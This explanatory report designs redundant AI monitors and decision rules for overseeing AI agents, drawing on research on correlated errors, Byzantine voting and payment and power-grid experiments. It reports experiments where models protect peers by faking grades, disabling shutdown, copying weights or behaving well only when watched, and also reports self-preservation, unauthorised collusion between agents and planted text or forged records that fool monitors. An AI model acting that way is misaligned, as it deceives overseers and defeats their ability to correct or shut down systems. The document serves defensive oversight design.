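*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Suppose the company tests two monitors on 1,000 dangerous changes. One misses 40, the other misses 50, and 20 of the misses are the same. If the misses were independent, they would share only about 2. The monitors are both right or both wrong in 95% of cases, compared with 91.4%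 by chance. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, (95 − 91.4) ÷ (100 − 91.4), or about 0.42. Zero would mean no more overlap than chance, and 1 would mean that the monitors always fail together. Once the company has the cases, the test takes an afternoon, and its result is a better guide to how different two monitors are than their brand names.

Similarity between a monitor and the agents it watches also matters. Goel and his co-authors had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' actual accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the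 test, 51% to 41%.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different developers. They acknowledge that their results are correlational and rest on multiple-choice questions. Neither they nor Kim's group tested today's models or asked any model to monitor an agent. But if the trend has continued, a company that builds both its agents and its monitors on the best models available will have monitors that tend to miss the agents' mistakes.

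### Whether one monitor would act against another

Several monitors are more useful if each would also report that another was compromised. This reporting can fail even if only one monitor is compromised, because an honest monitor may protect it.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, for this kind of behaviour. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up of an earlier version with seven models in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Each model worked at a fictional company as a critic of another AI agent, its peer, and had to grade the peer's work or manage the files containing the peer's weights. Grading honestly or handling the files faithfully would lead to the peer's shutdown or deletion. Nobody told the critic to prevent this. Company documents or a memory summary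 only described how well it and the peer had worked together.

All the models sometimes protected the peer, whether by raising its grades, switching off the shutdown mechanism, copying its weights to another server, or behaving honestly only when they believed people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. The models protected uncooperative peers too, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical. An operator would find an open refusal easier to deal with than a false grade, but the faulty system would still be running.

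The presence of a peer also made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had information about a peer, and in 1% otherwise. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a similar effect in a separate experiment with four models, where self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. But the models did not all behave alike, and Yang describes one pattern as full compliance with the shutdown.

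An outside replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models. The effect was mostly in the same direction, but its size sometimes differed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original results, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, their results also differed from their earlier ones, possibly because Google had changed the model. An operator therefore shouldn't use the 99.7% as a forecast, even for the same model.

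The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against the idea that AI models are loyal to other AIs in particular. They may instead be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, though nobody has established the cause.

The scenarios are artificial in ways that limit what they show about monitors. The critic knew that its grade would shut the peer down, and it had a record of their relationship, including a trust score out of 10. The peers were ordinary agents that had performed badly, not monitors that had approved malicious code. Google DeepMind found that the self-preservation seen in earlier experiments almost disappeared when the prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. According to Kahn, Dawn Song, who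 led the peer-preservation research, says her team's prompts contained no such language. Even so, the experiments show only that models can behave this way, not how often a working monitor would.

Even a moderate rate of monitors covering for each other would matter. Suppose the company relies on one monitor to expose another, and an honest monitor covers for a compromised one in 30% of cases. The chance that a compromise happens and goes unreported is then at least 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6% a year, which is 15 times the 0.04% for two independent monitors.

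The experiments suggest some easy precautions. When the company asks one monitor to check another's verdicts, it can withhold the other's name, its history and what will happen if the verdicts are wrong. It should also keep the monitors from exchanging messages or accessing each other's files. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had built themselves a message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. A person, or a program that follows fixed rules, should make the final comparison.

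### Which differences to pay for

Each kind of diversity removes a different shared cause of failure. The table starts with the kinds a designer should usually secure first. This order is based on judgement, not measurement, and an operator with unusual risks should change it.

| Difference between monitors | Shared cause it removes | What they may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholder | A stolen key or an insider that can change every monitor | Flaws in the models | More people on call and slower repairs |
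| Non-AI check | Backdoors, poisoned data and misaligned goals in AI models | Keys and machines | Catches only what fixed rules can describe |
| Base model | A backdoor or goal inherited from one model | Mistakes common to most good models | The second model is usually weaker |
| Evidence read | A trigger or misleading text in one source | A compromised model or key | Each monitor sees less of the work |
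| Maker | A dishonest supplier or a hijacked update channel | A base model that both makers use | Two contracts and two sets of updates to test |
| Training data | Poisoned examples, or labels that follow altered rules | The base model | Collecting and labelling a second set |
| Host | A break-in or power cut at one site | Everything inside the monitor | More servers to run and secure |

Having a different keyholder for each monitor matters most, because the other differences are irrelevant if one person can change every monitor. The danger is real, since stolen credentials played a part in both the Trivy attack and the July incidents at OpenAI. Separate keyholders cost little compared with training another model, and they don't make either monitor less accurate.

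A non-AI check comes next because it has no training data to poison and no acquired goals. It could be a network gateway that refuses connections to unknown addresses, or a program such as the Unfireable Safety Kernel. An attacker can't persuade it to make an exception, and a trigger hidden in a comment has no effect on it. But it can't distinguish a sensible repair from a disguised theft when it checks new code, so it can't replace the AI monitors. Its code still needs protection, and an insider can change its rules.

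Using a different base model removes the flaws that are hardest to fix, since retraining may not repair them. The operator has to ask each maker which base model it uses, because products with different names may use the same one. Giving the monitors different evidence protects better against manipulation. If an agent hides a theft behind a false comment, a monitor that reads only network traffic never sees the comment. However, some harm is visible only when the evidence is combined, as when harmless-looking code sends data to a harmless-looking address. If each monitor reads only half of the evidence, both may miss this, so the most dangerous actions may need at least one monitor that reads all of it.

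It still helps for monitors to have different makers, data and hosts, but they often share a deeper weakness, such as a backdoor in the same base model.

Diversity often means accepting a weaker monitor, because only one model can be the best. Suppose the best model misses 4% of dangerous changes. A second monitor built on the same model, with different instructions, might miss 80% of what the first one misses, so the pair would miss 3.2%. A weaker model from another developer might miss 10% of dangerous changes on its own but only a quarter of the ones that the best model misses, so that pair would miss 1%. The weaker model is therefore the better second monitor, although it would be the worse choice for a company using only one.

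A weaker monitor will probably raise more false alarms, which take up engineers' time. It may also be easier to compromise. If its yearly chance of compromise is 5%, compared with 2% for the best model, the chance that both monitors are compromised independently is 0.1%. That is still far below the 2% for two copies of the best model with a shared flaw, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 6.9%. Whether this matters depends on what one compromised monitor can do alone.

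### How more guards can mean less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar point about guards at nuclear sites in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Each guard added to prevent theft is also someone who might help the thieves. Sagan adds that redundancy can backfire because people may watch less carefully when they expect others to notice a problem, and because an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

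In the invented company, each monitor has a credential that can halt every machine. With one monitor, the chance that a hostile monitor holds this credential is 2% a year. With three independent monitors it is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, and with five it is 9.6%. Going from one monitor to three would make it much harder for an attacker to slip code past all of them, but it would also almost triple the chance that somebody hostile can shut the company down.

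Diversity slightly raises the chance that at least one monitor is hostile. If three identical copies had only shared causes of compromise, they would all be compromised together, and that chance would stay at 2%. It is about 5.5% if 10% of each monitor's risk comes from shared causes (β = 10%), and 5.9% if the monitors are fully independent. Diverse monitors help when an attacker must compromise all of them, but when any one is enough, they give the attacker more distinct targets.

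Sagan's point about shared responsibility applies mostly to the people who work with the monitors. If three monitors send alerts to three teams, each team may assume that another is dealing with a problem that all three can see. The company can prevent this by making one person responsible for answering each alert. Shared responsibility could also affect the monitors if each can read the others' verdicts and learns to go along with them. The company can prevent that by hiding the verdicts until every monitor has given its own.

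The tendency to take more risks is harder to prevent because it often looks like progress. Suppose a second monitor cuts the share of dangerous changes that go undetected from 4% to 1%. Managers then let the agents release ten times as many changes without human review. If the new changes are as likely to be dangerous as the old ones, two and a half times as many dangerous changes now reach customers. A company that adds a monitor should decide beforehand whether it wants more safety or more output, because the same improvement can't fully provide both.

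### Powers to duplicate and powers to split

A power is safe to duplicate if one compromised monitor can do little harm with it alone. Reporting problems is the clearest example. If two monitors can each raise an alert, a compromised one can't stop the other from reporting, and a false alert only wastes the time spent checking it. The company should still reserve part of its staff's time for each monitor, so that false alerts from a compromised one can't keep staff from checking the other's.

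Letting more than one monitor block individual actions is also fairly safe if an engineer can overturn a block within an hour. It is not safe if a block can stop an urgent repair or the replacement of the monitor itself. The decision rule determines how many monitors must agree before an action is blocked or allowed.

The company should split the power to halt every machine between its monitors. With two monitors and a β of 10%, the chance that a hostile monitor can halt everything is about 3.8% a year if either can act alone, and 0.23% if both must agree. But requiring agreement means an honest monitor can't stop an attack when its partner has failed or been compromised. The company can reduce this problem by letting each monitor halt one agent at a time and requiring agreement only for anything larger. Automatic software releases should also need approval from both monitors, because otherwise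 one hostile monitor could release any software.

Requiring two monitors to agree doesn't protect secrets, because each can copy whatever it reads. A second monitor with the same access doubles the number of places the code can leak from. The company has to divide the material instead. For example, it can give one monitor the code and the other the network records, and remove passwords before either monitor sees them. A few actions need a monitor with a complete view, and for each of these the company can show the monitor only the files involved.

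Only people should have the power to change, restart or remove a monitor. Monitors can supply evidence about each other, but they should not have this power, either alone or together. A compromised monitor would use it against the honest ones first, and the peer-preservation experiments give some reason to doubt that honest monitors would use it against a compromised one.

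## Setting the rule that combines the monitors' verdicts

A decision rule can err by allowing a bad action or by blocking a good one. Computer scientists call a rule safe if it never makes the first error and live if it never makes the second.

### One hostile monitor under three rules

Suppose the invented company runs three monitors. Each honest monitor misses 4% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 2% of good ones, independently of the others. A hostile monitor approves every bad action and blocks every good one.

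| Rule | Bad actions allowed, all honest | Good actions blocked, all honest | Bad actions allowed, one hostile | Good actions blocked, one hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve | 0.006% | 5.9% | 0.16% | 100% |
| Majority | 0.47% | 0.12% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Any may approve | 11.5% | 0.0008% | 100% | 0.04% |

The figures are illustrative. The two right-hand columns apply only when an adversary chooses to use the compromised monitor, because a monitor that constantly voted wrongly would soon attract attention.

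If all the monitors must approve an action, a hostile one can block anything, including its own replacement. If one approval is enough, it can let anything through by itself. Requiring two approvals from three monitors prevents both, but the hostile monitor can supply one of the two approvals a bad action needs, so the action passes if either honest monitor misses it. If each honest monitor independently misses 4% of bad actions, 7.8% get through, compared with 4% for a single honest monitor working alone.

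### Byzantine faults and the 2*f* + 1 rule

A component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including giving false answers, giving no answer, or giving different answers to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.

Suppose that up to *f* of *n* monitors are Byzantine, that the others always return the right verdict, and that an action runs once *k* monitors approve it. All *f* Byzantine monitors may approve a bad action, so *k* must be at least *f* + 1. They may all refuse a good action, leaving only *n* − *f* approvals, so *k* can be at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *n* − *f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. Withstanding one Byzantine monitor therefore takes three monitors and two approvals, and withstanding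 two takes five monitors and three approvals.

No rule works with fewer monitors. If one of two monitors is hostile, a split vote could mean that the hostile one is approving a bad action or refusing a good one. The verdicts look the same in both cases, but the action should be blocked in the first and allowed in the second.

The derivation assumes that the check has a factual answer, so that all honest monitors would agree on it. This holds for checking whether a payment goes to the supplier named in the order, but not for judging whether an email to a customer is appropriate, because honest monitors may reasonably differ on that.

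### When 3*f* + 1 monitors are needed

If more than one server counts the verdicts, a hostile monitor can make the servers reach different decisions when the honest monitors disagree. Suppose one honest monitor approves the email and another refuses it. The hostile third monitor sends an approval to one server and a refusal to the other. The first server sends the email, while the second records it as blocked.

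Four monitors prevent this if each server needs three matching verdicts. Any two groups of three share at least two monitors, and at least one of those is honest and sends both servers the same verdict. In general, two groups of *n* − *f* monitors share at least *n* − 2*f*. This overlap must be larger than *f* to guarantee an honest monitor, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. If the honest monitors disagree too much to produce three matching verdicts, they need further rounds of voting, or a person has to decide.

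Lamport and colleagues reached the same bound for a commander who sends orders to lieutenants. Suppose one lieutenant is ordered to attack, but another says he was told to retreat. The first can't tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the second is lying. An agent can create this problem by showing a harmless version of an action to some monitors and a different version to others. The simplest remedy is to have one component take a single copy of the action and send it to every monitor. Lamport and colleagues also showed that the bound disappears when messages carry unforgeable signatures, because a traitor can then no longer misreport what someone else said.

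A company with one vote counter, one copy of each action and factual checks therefore needs only 2*f* + 1 monitors.

### Applying the theory to AI

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building AI systems from 3*f* + 1 separate modules that vote on each decision. Four modules would tolerate one that is faulty or malicious, at about four times the computing cost. The paper describes a design and reports no experiment.

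The guarantee holds only if no more than *f* modules fail at once. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a single design flaw could affect more than *f* modules and void the guarantee, so they recommend using different algorithms, training data, hardware and suppliers. They cite the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth running independently written software in case a bug affected all four. They also note that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. Their proposal therefore assumes a diversity that AI models from different companies often lack.

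deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car with five modules. If four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, the car drives on. That is the right result if the fifth module is faulty, but the car could hit someone if that module is the only one with a clear view. deVadoss and Artzt accept that a high threshold can miss a danger that only one specialised module detects. Monitors that read different evidence are all specialised in this sense, so if even one objects to an irreversible action, the operator should have a person review the objection, even when the vote allows the action.

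*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the guarantees of the classical theory don't apply to networks of AI agents, because the theory assumes predictable, verifiable components and a fixed number of bad ones. This goes too far for approval votes, since the derivation of 2*f* + 1 doesn't require monitors to be predictable, only that no more than *f* of them be wrong about the action in question. The objection about a fixed number is more serious, because one poisoned update can raise the number of bad monitors from one to five overnight.

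Monitors can also follow every rule of the vote and still be wrong together. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) describe several AI validators that check whether a software account should get write access to a live system. Each validator proves its identity, votes once and replies on time, and enough approve the change, but it breaches a boundary meant to isolate the system. He and Yu propose separate limits on how many rule-following validators may wrongly approve an action and how many may fail to support a good one, with both estimated from tests. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) likewise bases the choice of validators on an estimate of risk drawn from how often they have failed together.

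### Lists of monitors that can fail together

If three monitors all read the same invoice, one forged invoice can fool all three. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) therefore replaces the number *f* with a list of the sets of monitors that may fail together. An action runs only if no single set on the list contains every monitor that approved it, which ensures that at least one of those monitors is honest. With a single list, a rule can be both safe and live only if no two sets on it together include every monitor.

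Zanolini's main step is to list separately the sets of monitors that an attack could fool into approving a bad action and the sets it could fool into blocking a good one. A compromised monitor can do either, so it belongs in sets on both lists. A safe and live rule exists exactly when no two sets, one from each list, together include every monitor.

Two small examples from the paper show why. The attacker can forge one record or plant one note that leads AI models to refuse a payment. A rule engine, a program that compares fields such as account numbers by fixed rules, ignores such notes but treats a forged record as genuine.

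Suppose an AI model reads the invoice, one rule engine reads the company's own record of the supplier, and another reads the supplier's website. Either attack fools at most one of the three, so requiring two approvals withstands either one.

If a second AI model replaces the rule engine on the website, a planted note can make both models refuse a correct payment while the remaining rule engine approves it. On another day, a forged supplier record can make that rule engine approve a fraudulent payment while both models refuse it. The vote counter receives the same verdicts on both days but should pay only on the first, so no rule for combining them can be right both times. This is a problem even if the two attacks never happen together, because the company must choose its rule before it knows which attack it will face.

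### Counting monitors that fail in one direction

When any monitor is as likely to fail as any other, the two lists reduce to a formula. Let *a* be the number of monitors that can be fooled only into approving, *r* the number that can be fooled only into blocking, and *b* the number that are compromised. A bad action may collect *a* + *b* wrongful approvals, so the threshold must be at least *a* + *b* + 1. A good action may lose *r* + *b* approvals, which leaves *n* − *r* − *b*. The threshold can be met only if

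*n* ≥ *a* + *r* + 2*b* + 1

If *a*, *r* and *b* are all 1, the company needs five monitors and three approvals. A bad action can get at most two approvals, and a good action gets at least three. With four monitors, a good action and a bad one could each get two. If the company assumed that all three unreliable monitors could fail in either direction, *f* would be 3 and it would need seven monitors.

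A compromised monitor counts twice because it can both approve bad actions and block good ones. The company can also use *a* and *r* to allow for honest mistakes. In the earlier example, three monitors, one of them hostile, allowed 7.8% of bad actions and blocked 4.0% of good ones. With the same error rates, five monitors, one of them hostile, would allow about 0.91% of bad actions and block about 0.23% of good ones if three approvals were required and the honest monitors' mistakes were independent.

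If two of the five monitors read the same document, one forgery can fool both. Then *a* is 2, and the company needs either a sixth monitor or a separate document for each of the five.

### The payment experiment

Zanolini tested the theory on an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices. He paired each of four small models, from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families, with each of three evidence sources: the invoice email, the company's record of the supplier, and the supplier's website. This made twelve monitors. Each saw the requested payment, the agent's written justification and its one source. The attacks either altered or added to a source, which four monitors read, or put persuasive text in the justification, which all twelve read.

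Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and success criteria before running a pilot of 2,200 test items. The classical theory with a single list failed in the pilot. Two of the sets of monitors that attacks had fooled together included all twelve, so no rule should have worked.

But every set of monitors that an attack had reliably fooled into approving fraud consisted of the four readers of one source, while the sets fooled into blocking correct payments contained eight to ten monitors spread across all three sources. A simple count can't handle both kinds of set, since the formula with *a* = 4, *r* = 10 and *b* = 0 requires 15 monitors. Two lists can, because in the pilot the monitors that still approved a correct payment under attack always read at least two sources between them. Zanolini's rule therefore approves a payment when its approvers have read at least two sources between them, however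 many monitors refuse.

He noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so he wrote a new set of predictions and tested them on 6,560 new items. The prediction about wrongful approvals held. On attacks kept back for testing, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to monitors that had been more accurate, blocked 7.4%. Both approved about 0.1% of the frauds. Most of these test payments carried an attack, so the percentages don't predict how many of a company's payments either rule would block on an ordinary day.

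### The attack that no rule could withstand

Zanolini had also predicted that no two sets, one from each list, would together include every monitor, but this was wrong. One persuasive text made ten of the twelve monitors block most of the correct payments it accompanied. The other two still approved, but both read the invoice email, and a forged invoice could make them both approve a fraud. As the protocol required, Zanolini reported the worst-case result for the twelve monitors as negative.

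Another pool, which Zanolini had also planned in advance, added a rule engine that compared each payment with the company's supplier record. Under the same attack, the rule engine and the two invoice readers covered two sources, so the payment went through. The condition on the two lists then held for every measured attack. In this pool, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 5.8%.

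A single rule engine isn't enough if an attacker persuades every AI monitor and also forges one record. When every AI monitor has been persuaded, withstanding *b* forged records takes 2*b* + 1 monitors that nobody can persuade, each with its own independent record. One forged record therefore requires three such monitors, and Zanolini concedes that three rule engines could do the whole job if every source were a neat table. Invoices and websites usually aren't, and a rule engine can't determine whether a code change meets its specification.

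The operator can also hide the persuasive text from the monitors. When Zanolini hid the agent's justification, none of the texts he had placed in it made any model family block more than about 7% of correct payments. The operator can't do this with a monitor whose job is to read the agent's reasoning.

Stronger models also helped, though Zanolini did not pre-register these tests. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored almost all of the planted instructions, but a forged record still fooled whichever monitor read it. In a pool of Opus and Astra monitors, every rule that needed approvals from two of the three sources made no errors on the held-back attacks, whether it counted votes or sources. Requiring unanimous approval blocked 31% of correct payments. DeepSeek-V3.2, though much larger than the twelve monitors, was about as easy to talk into blocking as some of the small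 ones, so an operator can't judge a model's resistance by its size.

### What the two-source rule does about a backdoor

The monitors in these experiments were fooled, not compromised, which affects the choice of rule. Suppose someone has put a backdoor in one of the four model families. The company runs that model on all three sources, so the trigger produces an approval from each source, and the two-source rule allows the payment.

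Zanolini also tested stricter rules. One refuses a payment if its approvers all share a source or all belong to one model family. Another refuses if one family and one source together account for every approver. The last two columns below come from counting approvals, not from tests.

| Rule for the twelve monitors | Frauds allowed | Correct payments blocked | Stops a backdoor in one family? | Stops that backdoor plus one forged source? |
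|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve approve | 0.0% | 99.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Seven approve | 0.0% | 57.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Five approve | 0.1% | 33.2% | Yes | No |
| Weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% | No | No |
| Two sources and two families | 0.1% | 5.2% | Yes | No |
| More than one family and one source | 0.0% | 20.6% | Yes | Yes |

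An operator worried about compromised monitors should therefore count model families as well as sources. Counting both raised the share of correct payments blocked from 0.9% to 5.2% in this experiment. Protecting against a backdoor and a forgery at the same time blocked a much larger share, so a company might use that protection only for its largest payments. None of these rules helps if all the families share a flaw.

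The evidence is still thin. Zanolini's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and covers one invented payment task. Payments suit the method because a company can check them against records the agent doesn't control. Zanolini expects similar results for refunds or changes of bank details, but is less sure about judgement calls and lists code changes among the next things to test. His attackers almost never persuaded monitors to approve fraud, but the attacks were limited, and a better-funded attacker might succeed.

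### Agreement based on the same evidence

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) found a similar weakness in a simulated local power grid. An AI agent proposes letting solar installations export more electricity, which raises the voltage. Before the change takes effect, a safety gate calculates whether the voltage will stay within its limit. The agent and the gate rely on the same estimate of the grid's condition, which depends partly on reports from the solar installations.

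When an attacker falsified those reports, a gate with standard checks for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Without the attack, it would have rejected 99% of the same requests. The gate calculated correctly from false data. Asking the solar installations for fresh readings hardly helped, because the attacker falsified those too.

Xia's alternative gate takes readings from up to four electricity meters that the attacker doesn't control and uses them to recalculate the voltage where the change will have the most effect. It can also try out part of the change and compare the result with the prediction. Under the same attack, this gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. When there was no attack, it rejected 22% of safe requests and the ordinary gate rejected 3%, although every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit.

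Independent evidence also has to be able to overrule the shared evidence. When Xia added the independent readings to the existing estimate, the false data outweighed them. The merged estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check, when both were tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests.

Xia then designed attacks against the new gate. One got 87% of unsafe requests through because the gate still used the installations' reported output to predict how far the voltage would rise. Using the operator's own settings for that prediction removed that weakness, but adapted attacks still succeeded 20% of the time. The study covers one simulated grid, and its gate is a calculation rather than an AI monitor.

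The invented company could make the same mistake with software. Suppose an agent submits a code change with a log showing that all the tests passed, and three monitors from different makers read the log and approve the change. If the agent altered the log, the three approvals provide no more evidence than one. At least one monitor should get the results directly from the machine that ran the tests, and the company should confirm that the agent can't edit them there. The company should also check where every other input to a verdict comes from and whether the agent can edit it, including the background data a monitor uses to interpret its evidence.

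The company also shouldn't leave the extra check to the agent's discretion. The Claude models in Xia's study usually consulted the independent meters without being told to. But after reading a planted note that said verification was unnecessary, two of the three models approved unsafe requests they would otherwise have caught.

### The component that counts the verdicts

However many monitors there are, some component has to count their verdicts and release the action. An attacker who controls that component can report three approvals when there were none. Zanolini's guarantees assume that nobody has compromised it, and deVadoss and Artzt warn that voting logic can introduce bugs.

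Signatures take away much of this power. Each monitor signs its verdict together with a hash of the exact action it judged and a number that is valid only once. The machine that carries out the action checks the signatures itself and confirms that they satisfy the rule. A compromised counter can't invent an approval, reuse an old one, or show the monitors a harmless action and release a different one. It can only withhold approvals, which blocks good actions.

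The company can deal with withholding by running several counters on separate machines and accepting a complete set of signed approvals from any of them. One honest counter is enough, rather than the majority needed with monitors, because no counter can forge the approvals it delivers.

deVadoss and Artzt also suggest that modules could exchange messages and count the votes among themselves. This removes the central counter but gives the monitors a channel through which they could influence or cover for one another. If the company wants distributed counting, it can place a small conventional program beside each monitor and let only those programs exchange signed verdicts.

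If a monitor doesn't answer by a set deadline, the counter should also treat that as a refusal. Otherwise, an attacker could get actions approved by disabling monitors. The deadline has to be longer than the monitors' normal delays, and a person should be available to review urgent actions when a monitor misses it.

A refusal is weak evidence that an action was bad, and weak evidence against the outvoted monitors, because planted text may have caused it. deVadoss and Artzt suggest isolating or restarting modules that often disagree with the rest. But in Zanolini's worst case, ten monitors were wrong and two were right, so a system that automatically removed dissenting monitors might have removed the two correct ones.

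The machine that carries out the action remains a single point of failure, because whoever controls it can skip the signature check. The company can keep the checking program small, base it on fixed rules and run it where neither the agents nor the monitors can change it. For software releases, the company can also have the production servers check the approvals again before installing anything, so an attacker would have to compromise those servers as well as the release machine.

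The voting threshold and the list of approved monitors need as much protection as the program that applies them. Someone who changes "three of five" to "one of five", or adds three monitors of their own to the list, can defeat the vote without altering any existing monitor. Changing the threshold or the list should therefore require the same approvals as removing a monitor.

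## Building a removal path that no single party controls

No single agent, insider or monitor should be able to remove a monitor, and no single party, least of all the monitor itself, should be able to prevent its removal. Giving one administrator a master password fails the first requirement, because anyone who steals the password can remove the monitor. Requiring every keyholder to agree fails the second, because any one of them can refuse or disappear.

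The IACR, an association of professional cryptographers, ran into the second problem in its 2025 election. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, three trustees each held part of the key to the results, and decryption needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to nullify the election. NDTV reports that future elections will need only two of the three parts. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a part, this change lowers the chance of losing the result from about 3% to 0.03%, but it also allows two dishonest trustees to collude.

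The operator also has to name the people who may use the removal path. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws on published safety frameworks and similar documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer governs its internal agents. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could contract it or pause or restrict the agents. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have such people without disclosing them.

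### A vote among five

Suppose the invented company runs five monitors, at most two of which are compromised. Removing a monitor requires votes from three of the other four.

If the accused monitor is honest, the two compromised monitors have only two votes and can't remove it. If the accused monitor is compromised, at most one of the voters is also compromised, so the three honest voters can remove it.

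| Compromised monitors among the five | Votes to remove an honest monitor | Votes to remove a compromised monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, so it stays | 4, so it goes |
| 2 | 2, so it stays | 3, so it goes |
| 3 | 3, so it goes | 2, so it stays |

A third compromised monitor breaks both guarantees. The three compromised monitors can remove the two honest monitors one at a time, and the honest monitors can't remove any of the three.

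Like a vote to approve an action, a removal vote needs at least 2*f* + 1 voters and a threshold of *f* + 1 to withstand *f* compromised voters. Barring the accused from voting makes no difference under this threshold, since it would never vote for its own removal. But if removal required everyone's agreement, the accused could veto it.

With five voters and a threshold of three, the vote to remove a compromised monitor fails if two monitors are compromised and one of the three honest ones is offline. Adding a sixth voter and keeping the threshold at three allows for one absence. Allowing for each further absence takes one more voter.

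### Evidence that every voter can check

The count assumes that honest voters reach the same conclusion, but they may not if they have different evidence. Suppose a log that proves the compromise reaches only two of the three honest voters. The third has no reason to vote for removal, so the compromised monitor stays. Two compromised voters might also get an honest monitor removed by showing an honest voter a forged log that makes the monitor look compromised. That voter would then give them the third vote they need.

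Every voter should therefore receive the same independently stored records, and the ballot can include a hash of those records so that voters can check that they are judging the same files.

The company should also decide in advance what evidence is enough to remove the monitor. Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a system must settle what people can physically stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It was able to cut off access, but it disputed whether the evidence justified the order, arguing that the weakness was narrow and already known. The government disclosed no specific national-security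 finding.

The company could agree that it has enough evidence to remove a monitor if engineers can reproduce a trigger, or if the running model's hash differs from the approved model's. If the monitor misses a case and no one can explain why, that might justify only suspending it while engineers investigate.

### Whether people or monitors should vote

The arithmetic is the same for people and AI models, but the assumption that at most two voters are compromised is riskier for AI models because one poisoned update could compromise all five. The peer-preservation experiments also suggest that an honest monitor might protect a compromised one. However, monitors can vote within seconds at any hour, while people are slower and an attacker can bribe, threaten or deceive them.

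Another advantage of human voters is that the compromised monitor doesn't get a vote. With five people voting, the rule can tolerate two dishonest voters in addition to the compromised monitor. If monitors vote on each other instead, the compromised monitor counts as one of the two.

A voting group of people and monitors can be weaker than it looks. Suppose the group has three people and two monitors, and removal takes three approvals. If the two monitors share a backdoor, they need only one dishonest person to remove an honest monitor that has no vote. The company could require two of the three approvals to come from people. But if both monitors refuse to remove a compromised monitor, all three people must agree, and one who is ill or dishonest can block the removal. This is a further reason to let only people vote and to limit monitors to calling a vote and supplying evidence.

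No organisation should employ more than two of the five keyholders, so the keyholders must come from at least three organisations. Removal takes three votes, so a party that controls three can both remove the monitor and block its removal, while a party that controls two can do neither. For example, the company and an outside auditor could each have two keyholders, and a major customer could have one. The contracts should set how quickly the outside keyholders must respond, including at night.

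US law does not yet give any public authority the power to break a deadlock. Perez found no American law or order written for AI that grants the power to halt a running system. A bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but Congress has not passed it.

### Splitting the signing keys

Keyholders vote by signing, and the machines that run the monitor check the signatures. The Update Framework (TUF), an open-source system for distributing software updates securely, offers a tested way to organise the keys. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues designed it assuming that attackers will eventually steal at least one key (*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, 2010).

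TUF divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys. A role can require a threshold of signatures, such as three from five keys, so a thief with two keys cannot sign for it. The third column below applies the roles to a monitor.

| Role | What its keys sign in TUF | Use for a monitor | What a thief with only this role's keys can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, including its own | Says who may approve or withdraw monitors | Take over the whole system |
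| Targets | The list of available files | Lists the approved versions | Nothing immediately |
| Release | A record of which lists belong together | Keeps the model, rules and code in step | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | A frequent notice of the latest release | Shows that the information is current | Hide newer versions for a limited time |

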